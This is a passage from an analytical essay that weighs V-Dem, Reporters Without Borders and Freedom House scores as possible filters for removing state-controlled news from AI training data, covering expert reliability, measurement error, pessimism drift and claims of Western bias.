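Only part of this score concerns state control of what the media publish. A country where the government runs most newsrooms might score 30 for political context, 35 for law, 45 for economics, 60 for sociocultural context and 40 for safety, which gives an overall score of 42. A second country, where the government mostly leaves the press alone but newspapers are going broke and criminal gangs kill reporters, might score 60, 55, 30, 45 and 20, which also averages 42. The first country's news is a reasonable target for a filter against state-controlled media. Excluding the second country's news would punish its journalists for being poor and in danger. A developer who insisted on using this index should at least look at the five component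 scores, which Reporters Without Borders publishes.

A count of abuses can be checked, but it may be low even where the press isn't free. In *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion*, Baron, Blair and colleagues (2024) warn that measures built on visible events can miss things like self-censorship. Where journalists have learned not to investigate the president, fewer of them are arrested. The questionnaire is meant to make up for this, so the index still depends on judgment.

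### Freedom House

*Freedom in the World* asks 25 questions, ten on political rights and fifteen on civil liberties. Each is worth up to 4 points, for a maximum score of 100. As Baron and colleagues note, the scores depend more on the freedoms people have in practice than on their legal rights. Analysts propose scores and defend them at review meetings, where they, Freedom House staff and outside advisers compare countries and agree on the final scores.

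Only one of the 25 questions asks whether the media are free and independent, so a country could in theory lose all four of its media points and still score 96. But a government that suppresses the press rarely respects other freedoms, so the overall score still gives some indirect information about the media. Freedom House stopped publishing its separate index, *Freedom of the Press*, after the 2017 edition.

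The review meetings can catch an analyst who is too harsh or has missed something. V-Dem has no equivalent, since its experts never discuss their answers. But when a meeting ends in agreement, nothing published shows how much the participants disagreed at the start. If one person argued for 1 point, another argued for 3, and they settled on 2, the published score would be the same as if everyone had chosen 2 from the start.

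### What outsiders can check

| | V-Dem | Reporters Without Borders | Freedom House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of error | Yes | No | No |
| Individual experts' answers | Yes, without names | No | No |
| Scores below the country total | By question | By component | By question |
| Written reasons | No | Short country profile | Yes, by question |

V-Dem publishes the most material for judging how precise a score is. Its main dataset has an uncertainty range for each country, year and question. A separate file contains the experts' own ratings and reliability scores for 273 indicators. V-Dem also releases the 1,800 simulated values behind each score. A developer can estimate the chance that a country's true score is below a cut-off by calculating the share of those values that fall below it.

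Freedom House explains its scores in writing, so an editor who thinks a country's media score is unfair can read the reasons for it and dispute them. V-Dem's ratings come with error margins but no reasons, so an editor can't dispute them this way. Freedom House's scores have no error margins, but a company that has to answer complaints about excluded text may find them easier to defend in public than V-Dem's, even if they are statistically weaker.

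### How far V-Dem's experts agree

*What Makes Experts Reliable?* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2018) examined the reliability scores (β) of V-Dem's experts on six randomly chosen questions. One was harassment of journalists, which 1,435 experts had rated. Their reliability on it averaged 1.20, with a standard deviation of 0.70. Averages on the other five questions ranged from 1.16, for oversight of the executive, to 1.40, for a country's autonomy from foreign control. The experts were least confident in their answers about harassment of journalists, with an average confidence of 0.74 out of 1, compared with 0.77 to 0.89 on the other questions.

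A β of 1.20 means that an expert's typical error is 1 divided by 1.20, or 0.83, which is large on a scale where the countries have a standard deviation of about 1. It isn't a percentage of agreement. An expert one standard deviation below the average has a β of 0.5 and a typical error of 2.0, so that person's answers add very little information to the model. An expert one standard deviation above the average has a typical error of 0.53.

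In the earlier example, two experts with a reliability of 1.2 who both used the lenient cut-off points would give the country at 0.5 the same answer only 28% of the time, although they would be within one step of each other 72% of the time. For a very unfree country with a z of −2, they would give the same answer 69% of the time. These percentages depend on the invented cut-off points, and agreement would be higher if the points were further apart. But the contrast between the two countries is realistic, since people tend to agree on extreme cases. Pemstein and colleagues report that their experts agree perfectly that political killings were systematic in Germany during the Holocaust and in Cambodia during the genocide, while their ratings of Cambodia in other years vary a good deal.

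Marquardt and colleagues also looked for what makes an expert diverge from the others. Experts who felt more confident were more reliable on five of the six questions. Those whose ratings of a country varied more over time were more reliable on all six, perhaps because they were paying closer attention. About one in twenty experts had rated Sweden as undemocratic or North Korea as democratic, and they were less reliable on four questions, including the one on harassment of journalists. The researchers found no consistent pattern for gender, age or type of employer. On harassment of journalists, experts who live in democracies were no more reliable than those who live under authoritarian governments, which is mildly reassuring about the local experts in repressive countries.

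Most of these effects were small once the researchers allowed for the uncertainty in the reliability scores. The country and year an expert rated explained 16% to 19% of the differences in reliability, so some places are probably harder to judge than others. A developer therefore couldn't fix the problem by selecting experts with the right credentials.

Experts can also agree and be wrong. β measures how far an expert departs from the others rating the same country, so it doesn't detect errors they all share. Examples would be growing pessimism about democracy and a common sympathy for Western governments. Coppedge and colleagues found that experts rating their own country tend to be harsher than foreigners, and that this was the only personal characteristic consistently linked to the ratings. The mix of locals and foreigners on a panel could therefore affect a country's score, although the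 model's adjustment for strictness should remove some of the effect.

### When few experts answer

A country's score is less certain when fewer experts rate it. In a simplified version of the model, where experts have the average reliability of 1.2, make independent errors and report exactly what they perceive, the typical error in a country's score is about 0.35 with five experts, 0.43 with three and 0.64 with one. If the estimated score is half a point above the cut-off, the chance that the country's true level is below the cut-off is about 8% with five experts, 12% with three and 22% with one. The real figures would be higher, because experts choose among a few answers instead of reporting a precise perception, and because V-Dem also has to estimate their reliability.

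The effect appears in real data for Cambodia, which has had fewer experts than the United States or Germany. On political killings, Cambodia's uncertainty ranges often span three of the five possible answers, while those for the other two countries usually span two. Coppedge and colleagues admit that they can't always find five experts for small and little-studied countries, and that in rare cases one person fills in every survey for a country. If that person misunderstands the country, its scores on elections, courts and media could all be affected.

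A small panel's average is also sensitive to who joins and leaves. When one of four experts changes an answer by one step, the raw average moves by a quarter of a step, compared with a sixth on a panel of six. Replacing an expert can have the same effect even if nothing in the country has changed. V-Dem found that new experts who rated only recent years used different standards from those who had rated every year since 1900. It now has new experts rate a few earlier years too, such as 1925 and 1950, which has brought their scores closer to the others'. It also adjusts for the difference in standards for some experts who joined earlier.

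V-Dem deliberately makes its estimates look less certain by counting any period in which no expert changes an answer as one observation. It does this because experts can drag a single answer across decades of a country's history on the online form. If each year counted separately, five experts who gave a stable democracy top marks for 70 years would appear to have agreed 70 times. Pemstein and colleagues think this approach is probably too cautious, but when the scores are used to delete text, it is better to understate certainty than to overstate it.

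### How far the indices agree with one another

Coppedge and colleagues report that V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index correlates at .90 with Freedom House's political rights scores and at .85 with Polity2, another widely used democracy measure (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation for press freedom could be higher or lower, and the evidence for it is more indirect. V-Dem's measures of censorship and free expression could stand in for the World Press Freedom Index in Waight and colleagues' study, which would be unlikely if the two sources ranked countries very differently.

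Two indices that correlate at .90 can still differ on many countries near the middle of the scale. Much of the correlation comes from countries at the ends, such as Norway and Eritrea, which any sensible index will put near the top and the bottom. Suppose two such indices both have scores that follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. Among countries that score between 40 and 60 on the first index, the correlation falls to about .5. A country's score on one index will typically be around 9 points away from what its score on the other would predict. If a developer set the cut-off at 50, the two indices would put about one country in seven, or roughly 26 out of 180, on opposite sides of it.

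Correlation also ignores differences in level. If one index scored every country exactly 15 points lower than another, the two would correlate perfectly but still disagree about every country within 15 points above the cut-off on the higher index. Coppedge and colleagues compared V-Dem's official Electoral Democracy Index with alternative versions, including one that only averages the five components and one that only multiplies them, and found correlations of .94 to .99. But the imaginary country with clean elections and a restricted press scores 0.80 under the averaging version and 0.36 under the multiplying one. A cut-off at 0.50 would delete its text only under the multiplying version.

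Indices can also disagree about whether a country is getting better or worse. Baron and colleagues compare V-Dem with political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng's index, which uses facts that are easier to observe, such as whether a leader faces term limits and how many journalists are in jail. The two indices were similar for Turkey until about 2012. V-Dem's score then fell steeply, with only five other countries declining as much over the period, while the Little and Meng index hardly moved. For Brazil, the two moved in opposite directions from 2016, and by 2020 Brazilian democracy was at its worst since 2000 on V-Dem but at its best on the other index.

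For Turkey, Baron and colleagues side with the experts. A separate record of political events includes the state's violent repression of mass protests in 2013, and a failed coup and widespread arrests in 2016. These events would not have changed the kind of indicators that Little and Meng use. Their reading seems fair, but it required someone to study the country's history in detail, which an automatic filter doesn't do.

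Two indices may agree because they draw on the same information. Experts in different projects probably read many of the same news stories and human rights reports, and they may well look at each other's rankings. If two indices both place a country below the cut-off, that is better evidence than one alone, but the two findings aren't fully independent.

### A country near the cut-off

Suppose a developer excludes news from every country that scores below 40 on the World Press Freedom Index, the range labelled "very serious", and a country scores 42. Reporters Without Borders publishes no margin of error, so the standard error used here, 4 points, is an assumption. It means that about two thirds of scores fall within 4 points of the truth. The cut-off is 2 points, or half a standard error, below the country's score. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that its true score is below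 40 is Φ(−0.5), or about 31%.

The result depends heavily on the assumed error. A standard error of 2 would lower the chance to 16%, and one of 8 would raise it to 40%. The chance also falls quickly as a country's score rises above the cut-off. With a standard error of 4, a country at 44 has a 16% chance of truly belonging below 40, and a country at 48 has only a 2% chance.

A yes-or-no filter discards this information. It keeps all the news from the country at 42, just as it keeps all the news from Norway. If next year's score is 39, the filter deletes everything, although the chance that the country is truly below 40 has only risen from 31% to 60% and the change could easily be noise. If the true score stayed at 42 and each year's edition had an independent error of the same size, the filter's decision would change from one year to the next 43% of the time. Errors in real indices probably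 carry over from year to year, because many of the same people answer again, so the decision would flip less often but a mistaken exclusion would last longer.

The problem also occurs with V-Dem's published scores. The uncertainty range for the American score on the Liberal Democracy index implies a standard error of about 0.055. A filter with a cut-off of 0.60 would exclude American news, even though this error leaves a roughly three in ten chance that the true score is above 0.60.

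A more careful rule would weigh the harm each kind of mistake does. If wrongly deleting a country's news does four times as much harm as wrongly keeping it, the developer should exclude the country only when it is at least 80% likely to be below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 40 and a standard error of 4, that means excluding only countries that score under about 36.6. A developer could apply this rule directly to V-Dem's data, but would first have to guess the size of the error in scores from Reporters Without Borders or Freedom House.

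## Whether experts have grown too pessimistic about democracy

V-Dem's margins of error reflect disagreement among experts, so they would not show a change of mood that all of them shared. If years of alarming news about democracy made experts everywhere a little harsher, scores would fall even in countries where nothing had changed. A filter with a fixed cut-off would then start deleting news from those countries.

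Political scientists have argued over whether experts have grown too pessimistic about democracy since Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), questioned the common view that democracy is in global decline. Backsliding is the gradual weakening of democratic institutions by people in power. Average V-Dem and Freedom House scores had fallen modestly over the previous decade, but Little and Meng found hardly any decline in facts that take little judgment to record.

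### The facts Little and Meng counted

They treat an indicator as objective if qualified people with the same information would all give the same answer. The winner's share of the vote meets this standard, but experts can reasonably disagree about whether an election was "free and fair". Most of their indicators concern elections. Leaders who ban parties or take over the media usually want to stay in power, so if these tactics were succeeding more often, ruling parties should be losing less often.

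| Indicator | Trend |
|---|---|
| Ruling parties losing elections | Rose until about 2000, roughly steady since |
| Winners' share of votes or seats | Fell |
| Several parties able to compete | Rose in the 1990s, steady since |
| Constitutional term limits | Spread after the Cold War, flat in recent decades |
| Leaders trying to evade term limits | 60 of 234 cases from 2000 to 2018 (34 successful), no clear trend |
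| Journalists jailed | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered | Falling since about 2008 |

Only the last two rows concern the media. They show opposite trends, and both are hard to interpret. A government that controls the courts can jail its critics, while a weaker one may resort to violence, so murders could fall because governments have switched to jailing critics. Recent arrests may also be easier to discover than older ones.

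Little and Meng combined twelve indicators into a summary index, which stayed roughly level while the expert-coded indices declined. They left out the figures on journalists, partly because these are zero for most countries in most years. Their index therefore contains almost no information about the media, the part of democracy that matters most for filtering news.

### How a shared mood could lower the scores

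In their model, all experts receive the same shock to the information or standards they use. The change in the average score is then:

**change in score = real change + change in shared bias**

Bias in expert ratings produces a false trend only if it changes over time, because a constant bias, however large, cancels out when years are compared. Little and Meng suggest several reasons why it might have changed. Phones and social media make abuses easier to see, so experts may hear of more of them even if governments behave no worse. Standards may also have risen, and experts alarmed by events in the United States may expect the same problems elsewhere.

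V-Dem's correction for strict and lenient experts assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time. If every expert on a country switched from the lenient standards in the earlier example to the strict ones, their answers would look the same as if the country's true level had fallen by 0.5 (the 0.6 gap in cut-off points ÷ the reliability of 1.2). No statistical method could tell the change in standards from a real decline using those answers alone.

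The evidence that the bias has grown is only suggestive. Mentions of democratic backsliding and erosion rose sharply in the *New York Times* and in academic work during the 2010s. But coverage would also increase if democracy were declining, as Little and Meng acknowledge.

Leaders may instead have switched to subtler methods, such as putting pressure on courts and broadcasters, which experts notice but simple counts don't capture. Little and Meng answer that leaders who had become good at this should be winning more elections, by larger margins. That argument is fair for elections but less convincing for the media, since a government can take over most newsrooms and still lose votes because of a bad economy.

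### What they do not claim

Little and Meng inferred that expert bias probably explains some of the gap between the two kinds of indicator, but they did not test for it. They argued that people who announce a global decline should have to provide stronger evidence. They did not claim that any country's score is wrong, and they believe that democracy has recently eroded in Hungary and Venezuela, for example.

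They also warn against using their index to score single countries. Its failure to register Turkey's decline, described earlier, supports that warning and does little to weaken their argument about the world average.

Little and Meng, responding to critics in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), calculate how little a few countries affect the world average democracy score. If experts had wrongly marked down ten countries by a fifth of the scale, the average across 200 countries would fall by only 0.01 (0.2 × 10 ÷ 200). A developer relying on those scores could delete ten countries' news from its training data because of such mistakes. Checking the world average would neither rule out these mistakes nor identify the countries affected.

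### V-Dem's tests of its own experts

V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They concede that their model probably couldn't correct the scores if all of a country's experts became stricter together. They consider such a shift unlikely because experts answer specific questions with defined answers instead of rating "democracy" as a whole. They also looked for signs of what they call "bad-vibes bias".

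Pessimism shared by all the experts should lower scores almost everywhere. But between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index clearly fell in 32 countries, clearly rose in 11, and showed no clear change in more than 100. The size of yearly changes has also become less uniform across countries. This is good evidence against a large, uniform shift toward pessimism, but weaker evidence against a small one, which might not produce a clear change in any single country, or against pessimism that mainly affects ratings of countries in the news.

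The declines also differed by subject. Questions about elections were the least likely to show a clear fall, while those about free expression, censorship and the repression of civil society were among the most likely. Both sides could therefore be partly right, since elections may be holding steady while conditions for the media get worse. V-Dem's later figures continue the pattern, with freedom of expression deteriorating in 44 countries in 2024, up from 35 a year earlier, according to AlphaGalileo's *Restrictions to freedom of expression as democracy loses ground* (2025). Freedom House's *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (Gorokhovskaia, 2024) similarly attributes the disagreement to the range of indicators each side uses.

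Knutsen and colleagues also checked whether experts had lowered their old ratings, which V-Dem allows them to do at each update. Fewer than 1.4% had changed any score on the 23 questions behind the electoral index since 2019, and the changes did not lean towards pessimism. But this test would miss experts whose standards had risen if they left their old answers alone and judged new years more harshly, which might produce the false decline that Little and Meng describe.

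### Are the most engaged experts gloomier?

Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, has surveyed colleagues and the public about US democracy since 2017. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey et al., 2024) used 19 waves of these surveys to test whether the experts most immersed in the subject were also the most pessimistic. Most of the researchers belong to Bright Line Watch, and they acknowledge that they are the kind of worried experts who might be biased.

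Political scientists who answered many surveys rated American democracy about the same as those who answered one or two. In October 2022, those who tweeted about American democracy at least weekly rated it 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 68 among Twitter users who tweeted about it less often or never and 65 among those who did not use Twitter.

Of 544 political scientists asked about V-Dem in a 2023 survey, 44 had worked as its experts. Those whom V-Dem had invited rated 12 of 13 countries higher than the others did, with Turkey the exception. V-Dem therefore doesn't seem to recruit unusually pessimistic people, at least from American universities. However, too few respondents had rated the country they covered for V-Dem, so their scores couldn't be compared with other people's.

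The experts consistently rated American democracy about 10 points higher than the public did, and the gap was widest in 2023, so the experts had not become gloomier relative to the public. But the public follows much of the same news, and a mood that affected both groups equally would leave the gap unchanged. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues say they could also miss a shift across the whole discipline, and that their surveys began after the bias would have started.

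In the surveys, the experts also agreed more with Democratic voters than with Republican voters. Across 30 democratic principles, such as equal voting rights and judicial independence, the experts' assessments correlated at around 0.80 with those of Democrats, while their agreement with Republicans fell sharply after 2019. The experts may lean Democratic, or Democrats may have judged these matters more accurately, and the surveys can't show which. Either way, an American company that deleted text based on such ratings should expect critics to call the decision partisan.

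### An experiment on V-Dem's experts

*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test so far. Several of its researchers also wrote V-Dem's earlier reply, but the team registered most of its analyses in advance and got comments on the design from Little and Meng. The team surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those active in 2024. Among those surveyed, 88% thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade, and those who were more pessimistic about the world were also more pessimistic about their own country.

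To test whether experts' views of global democracy affect their views of their own country, the researchers randomly varied the order of the questions. About half the experts were asked about global democracy first, and the others about their own country first. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), the first group rated the trend in their own country 0.31 on average, and the second group rated it 0.35. The difference of −0.04 was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.02).

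The survey also asked experts about the trend in their country's restaurant quality. Those who had just considered global democracy were less positive about it, by a statistically significant 0.08. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that a gloomy prompt can affect experts' views on other subjects but not on the one they know well. The results don't establish that contrast, because the confidence interval for the effect on democracy also includes −0.08. A single question is also a very weak substitute for a decade of bad news, especially since most of the experts already believed democracy was declining.

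The researchers then examined how the experts' actual V-Dem ratings of their own countries had changed between about 2012 and 2023. Among experts on the same country, those who were gloomier about the world had recorded somewhat steeper declines. Their views of the country itself predicted the changes better, as they should. The researchers estimated that if the panel were as optimistic about the world as it is now pessimistic, the typical rating would show a rise of 0.04 instead of a fall of 0.03, where 1 means moving from the lowest answer to the highest.

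The effect of experts' pessimism is about as large as the average decline in their ratings, though it is small compared with the differences between countries, and Marquardt and colleagues call its role minor. These experts lowered their ratings on the liberal democracy questions by 0.03 on average. Their average view of the global trend was 0.18 on a 0-to-1 scale, where 0.50 is neutral. The study estimates the link between that view and the ratings at 0.09, which implies that neutral experts would have given ratings about 0.03 higher (0.09 × 0.32), enough to cancel the decline.

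This calculation doesn't show that pessimism caused the decline. An expert who sees democracy failing in one country may conclude that it is failing everywhere, which would produce the same correlation. Still, the study's results are consistent with a drift of a few hundredths of the scale and make a much larger one unlikely.

All these tests concern V-Dem or American academics. Freedom House's review meetings could correct shared pessimism or spread it, and outsiders can't check which.

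### Hidden judgments in objective facts

V-Dem's researchers also dispute that Little and Meng's indicators are objective. Coders have to decide whether a new party is the old ruling party under another name, or which round of an election to count. In the election dataset behind several of the indicators, two people coding the same case agreed 83% of the time on average, ranging from 58% to 98% depending on the question.

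Even perfect agreement would not make a measure accurate. Knutsen and colleagues imagine a rule that counts a country as democratic if its official name includes the word "democratic". Everyone would apply this rule identically, but it would count North Korea as a democracy. They found a similar problem in the summary index, which gave China a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. China had term limits on paper, and the index had data for China on only four of its twelve indicators.

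Little and Meng reply that critics are using the index for country comparisons it was not designed to make. They also point out that V-Dem draws much the same distinction. Its codebook separates factual variables, which staff and research assistants code, from those that country experts code, and its model assumes that only the experts' answers contain random error. Both sides accept that some questions require more judgment than others, but they disagree about how much reassurance stable results on the low-judgment questions provide about the rest.

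In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) found that language models mostly agreed with V-Dem's experts. Where they differed, some models were consistently too pessimistic and others too optimistic, so a language model does not offer a neutral second opinion. Some of the agreement may come from memorization, because V-Dem's scores were public before the models were trained, as *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) points out.

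In *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, the philosopher Sharon Crasnow (2025) argues that the two sides use "objective" to mean different things. Crasnow distinguishes the objectivity of people, of methods, and of the resulting account of the world. Little and Meng worry about whether the people are objective, and V-Dem responds largely by pointing to its methods. Neither settles whether a score measures democracy correctly, because there is no independent standard to check it against.

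Early makers of thermometers had a similar problem, because they had no trustworthy thermometer to test theirs against. Scientists solved it gradually, using imperfect instruments to improve their theories and the theories to build better instruments. Crasnow proposes judging measures of democracy in the same way, by how well they fit with theory, evidence and the purposes of research. She says this does not vindicate V-Dem. Experts, theories and data could also fit together well and still be wrong if they all reflect the same outlook. Her account also implies that an index can be objective enough for one purpose and not for another. V-Dem's scores have proved useful in research on how countries change, but they have no such record as a tool for choosing training text.

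### What a drift would do to a filter

Michael Coppedge, one of V-Dem's founders, told Science News in *Is U.S. democracy in decline?* that V-Dem's data are "very good for tracking changes within countries over time". Those comparisons would become unreliable if the experts who rate countries grew stricter.

Suppose 179 countries are spread evenly along V-Dem's scale from 0 to 1, and growing pessimism among experts lowers every score by 0.03. About five countries (179 × 0.03) would fall below any cut-off, even though their media had not changed. If experts instead became more lenient because they had grown used to censorship, a similar number would rise above the cut-off, and their state-controlled news would return to the training data. A drift of this size affects only countries near the cut-off, and it could not explain most of the fall in the American Liberal Democracy score, from 0.85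 in 2015, according to Science News, to 0.57 in 2025, according to V-Dem's current data.

Drift in experts' standards can also distort a single corpus, because web crawls contain articles from many years. If a developer matched each article to its country's score in the year of publication, rising standards would make the filter stricter on recent text. A newspaper that was equally independent in both years could have its 2014 articles included and its 2024 articles excluded.

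Ranking countries within each year would avoid much of this. If every score falls by the same amount, the order doesn't change, so a rule that excludes the 30 lowest-scoring countries still excludes the same ones. But the rule would also exclude exactly 30 countries if press freedom really had improved or declined worldwide. Ranking also wouldn't help if experts became harsher only about countries that attract a lot of coverage, and it would still depend on V-Dem's comparisons between countries.

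Whichever rule a developer uses, they need to recheck any country that newly falls into the excluded group. A new censorship law, the takeover of a broadcaster or a wave of arrests would suggest that the country's media had really changed. If nobody can point to such an event, the experts' standards may have changed instead.

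## Whether the indices favour Western countries and their allies

Unlike pessimism about every country, a bias towards some countries changes the ranking, so two equally free countries could end up on opposite sides of a filter's cut-off because one of them is an American ally. Critics often call the indices Western, but they may mean any of four things:

- The indices define democracy by liberal rights, such as free speech and independent courts, and give little credit for other goods, such as reducing poverty.
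- Most of the people who rate countries are Westerners or trained in the West.
- Governments with interests of their own pay for the ratings.
- Allies of the United States get better scores than they deserve.

Claims about who funds an index, who sits on its scoring panel and whether its scores are biased need separate evidence, because an organisation could take government money and still score countries fairly, and a panel with no Westerners could still favour American allies.

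### The complaint from India

As India's scores fell, Sanyal and Arora examined Freedom House, V-Dem and the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index in *Why India Does Poorly on Global Perception Indices* (2022), and accused the index makers of arbitrary scoring. Both worked for the Economic Advisory Council to India's prime minister, which published their working paper without endorsing its opinions. Sanyal was blunter on social media, where he called the influence of "a tiny cabal of Western think tanks" a form of neo-colonialism (ANI, *A few Western think tanks' clout in perception-based indices*, 2022).

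India's Freedom House score fell from 77 in 2018 to 66 in 2022, and its status from Free to Partly Free. Its score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy index fell from 0.57 in 2013 to 0.36 in 2021, by which time V-Dem called it an "electoral autocracy". Freedom House had previously rated India Partly Free in 1991–96, when it was liberalising its economy, and during the Emergency of 1975–76, when the government suspended elections, censored the press and jailed opponents. Sanyal and Arora ask what those periods have in common with the present.

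Freedom House labelled India Partly Free both in 2022 and during the Emergency, mainly because the category is very broad. In 2022 India had 33 points for political rights and 33 for civil liberties, and two more points for civil liberties would have made it Free under Freedom House's rules. The shared label therefore doesn't mean that Freedom House thought the two periods equally repressive, but a filter that used the label would treat them as if they were.

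Sanyal and Arora also observe that India's V-Dem scores held steady on matters of fact but fell on matters of opinion. The share of the population with the right to vote stayed at 100%, while the score for freedom of expression fell from 0.88 to 0.60 between 2013 and 2021. The same pattern would appear if the decline were real, because a government can put pressure on newspapers without taking away anyone's vote.

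Sanyal and Arora are more persuasive on some of the evidence behind the scores. Freedom House's report on India cited the killing of five journalists in 2021, the highest number for any country. They reply that this was 11% of the world total in data that exclude China, while India has 22% of the world's population outside China. India's toll was therefore about half the average in proportion to its population.

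Several of their comparisons with other countries are weak. They object that Freedom House gave 77 points to Northern Cyprus, which only Turkey recognises as a state, and 84 to Mongolia, which had one-party rule until 1990. But people can be free in a territory that lacks diplomatic recognition or a long democratic history. Hong Kong is a better example. The Economist Intelligence Unit gave it 8.53 out of 10 for civil liberties in 2021, against 6.18 for India, although Beijing had imposed a national security law on the city the year before. That score is hard to defend, but it favours a Chinese territory, so it suggests careless scoring more than bias towards the West.

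Sanyal and Arora complain that the organisations reveal almost nothing about their experts, but Freedom House names its analysts in its annual report, as Bush and Platas (2024) point out in *National Identity and Democracy Ratings*. V-Dem withholds its experts' names but publishes each expert's scores.

India has a financial stake in these scores because all three indices feed into the World Bank's governance indicators, which Sanyal and Arora say account for roughly 18–20% of a country's credit rating. They want the Indian government to ask the World Bank to demand more transparency from the index makers, and they want Indian think tanks to produce their own indices. If an AI company used the same scores to choose its training data, India would have another reason to contest them, but there would be no body like the World Bank to which it could complain.

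### Liberal rights and other ideas of democracy

The indices rest on a liberal idea of democracy. Freedom House awards 60 of its 100 points for civil liberties and none for health or income. It says its standards come largely from the UN's 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights and apply to every country, whatever its culture or wealth. In a 2021 white paper, *China: Democracy That Works*, the Chinese government argued that a country's own people should judge whether it is democratic, not a few outsiders. That principle is hard to apply where people can't safely publish an unfavourable judgment.

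V-Dem avoids part of this objection by publishing separate measures for several ideas of democracy, including how equally social groups can take part in politics and how actively citizens take part. According to Sanyal and Arora, India's scores on these two measures barely changed between 2013 and 2021, while its score on the headline Liberal Democracy index fell by more than a third.

The choice of questions also affects scores. Sanyal and Arora point out that an index could reasonably ask whether voters elect the head of state, and that Sweden, Norway and the United Kingdom would then lose points for being monarchies. They also criticise V-Dem's measure of direct popular votes, on which India scores zero and Cuba 0.15. The criticism is fair, but the United States also scores zero, and the measure counts only towards V-Dem's participatory index.

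People who use the same words may still apply different standards. Bush and Platas showed experts on Uganda short descriptions of imaginary political situations and asked them to rate how free each one was on a scale from 0 to 4. In one, a man who dislikes the government's policies plans to vote for a party that is campaigning openly to change them. Foreign experts rated this 3.3 on average, and Ugandan experts rated it 2.5. V-Dem uses the vignettes described earlier to correct for such differences, but Freedom House has no comparable statistical correction.

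The argument over definitions matters less for a filter than for a ranking of democracies. A critic who thinks fighting poverty matters more than free speech can still agree that a government runs a particular newspaper. But the more an index measures besides control of the news, the more a filter based on it depends on a contested idea of good government. This is another reason to prefer V-Dem's media questions to its democracy indices.

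### Who the raters are

Organisations based in wealthy countries, mainly in Europe and North America, produce about 95% of the indices that compare countries' performance, and American organisations produce nearly half, according to figures that Bush and Platas cite. Rao complains in *Are Global Indices Unfair to India?* that much of the research on Indians' lives has been done abroad. But an organisation can recruit raters from other countries. V-Dem, for example, draws most of its experts from the countries they rate.

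Bush and Platas analysed ratings by nearly 2,300 V-Dem experts on 180 countries to find out whether experts' nationality affects their scores. They compared nationals' and foreigners' ratings of the same country on 71 questions that call for judgment.

| Questions | Nationals more favourable | Nationals harsher | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Civil liberties | 12 | 5 | 2 |
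| Media | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| All 71 | 43 | 14 | 14 |

The media row is the most relevant to filtering news, and it is reassuring because nationals and foreigners mostly agreed. However, these counts show how often a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was. With so many ratings, even a small difference could be significant.

Experts also gave an overall democracy score out of 100 for their main country in 2012. Nationals' scores were 6.9 points higher than foreigners' across the whole sample, but the difference disappeared when Bush and Platas compared experts on the same country. Much of the gap therefore came from differences between countries in the share of raters who were local. That share is highest in Europe and lowest in the Middle East, North Africa and Oceania.

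In rich countries, nationals gave higher scores than foreigners did, while in poor countries they gave slightly lower ones. This suggests that rich countries may benefit from having more of their own citizens among the raters, and it runs against the idea that foreigners are generally too harsh on the global South.

V-Dem's methodologists found that experts tend to be harsher on their own country, but Bush and Platas found the opposite on most questions. The two analyses may differ in their samples and statistical methods. Their disagreement is a reason not to adjust every score by a fixed amount to account for the share of foreigners on a panel.

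Bush and Platas found that experts' nationality made a large difference to how they rated Uganda. They invited 220 experts on the country to answer Freedom House's 25 questions, and 118 responded. Among those who knew enough to be included, Ugandans scored the country about 11 points higher than foreigners did. The foreigners' average was on the border between Not Free and Partly Free, while the Ugandans' was well within Partly Free. Freedom House's review meetings might have narrowed the gap, and nobody knows which group was more accurate.

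The groups had relied on different information. Foreign experts followed fewer Ugandan news sources and knew less about Ugandan politics, but the difference in scores remained after Bush and Platas accounted for this. Among V-Dem's experts, nationals relied more on official records and personal experience, and foreigners relied more on international news. Either approach could mislead, since official records may make a government look better than it is and international reporters may visit only when something has gone wrong.

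These comparisons cover the experts' citizenship and residence but not where they studied, so they can't show whether a Western education shapes local experts' views too. If it does, recruiting more nationals would change the indices less than the critics hope.

Bush and Platas also asked professionals who use such ratings, including aid officials, how much they trusted ratings of Uganda from different sources. Foreigners trusted the ratings by foreign experts and by Freedom House more than those by Ugandan experts, while Ugandans trusted their compatriots' ratings more than Freedom House's. In *The Politics of Rating Freedom*, Bush (2017) argues more generally that Freedom House's ratings gained authority in the United States largely because their users shared the raters' ideas about freedom. An American AI company might therefore find an index convincing for reasons that its users in Kampala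 or Delhi don't share.

### Who pays for the ratings

Freedom House has relied heavily on US government funding. Royce, in *Freedom House Ratings’ Distortion by US Attitude*, calculates that federal money made up 38% of its funding in 1991–92 and 85–94% in every financial year from 2012–13 to 2020–21. Of 39 senior leaders in 2000, 62% held posts in the US government or a major American party at some point in their careers. Royce works at HSE University in Moscow and urges academics to stop using the ratings to measure democracy. Russia banned Freedom House as an "undesirable organization" in 2024. The funding figures come mostly from Freedom House's own accounts and earlier research by Bush, so readers can accept them without trusting a Russian institution.

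The percentages cover all of the organisation's work, not only its country ratings. It has also supported people challenging the governments of Serbia, Ukraine and Egypt, among others, according to Wikipedia's entry *Freedom House*. This is arguably a more direct conflict of interest than the funding, because the organisation rates governments whose opponents it has helped.

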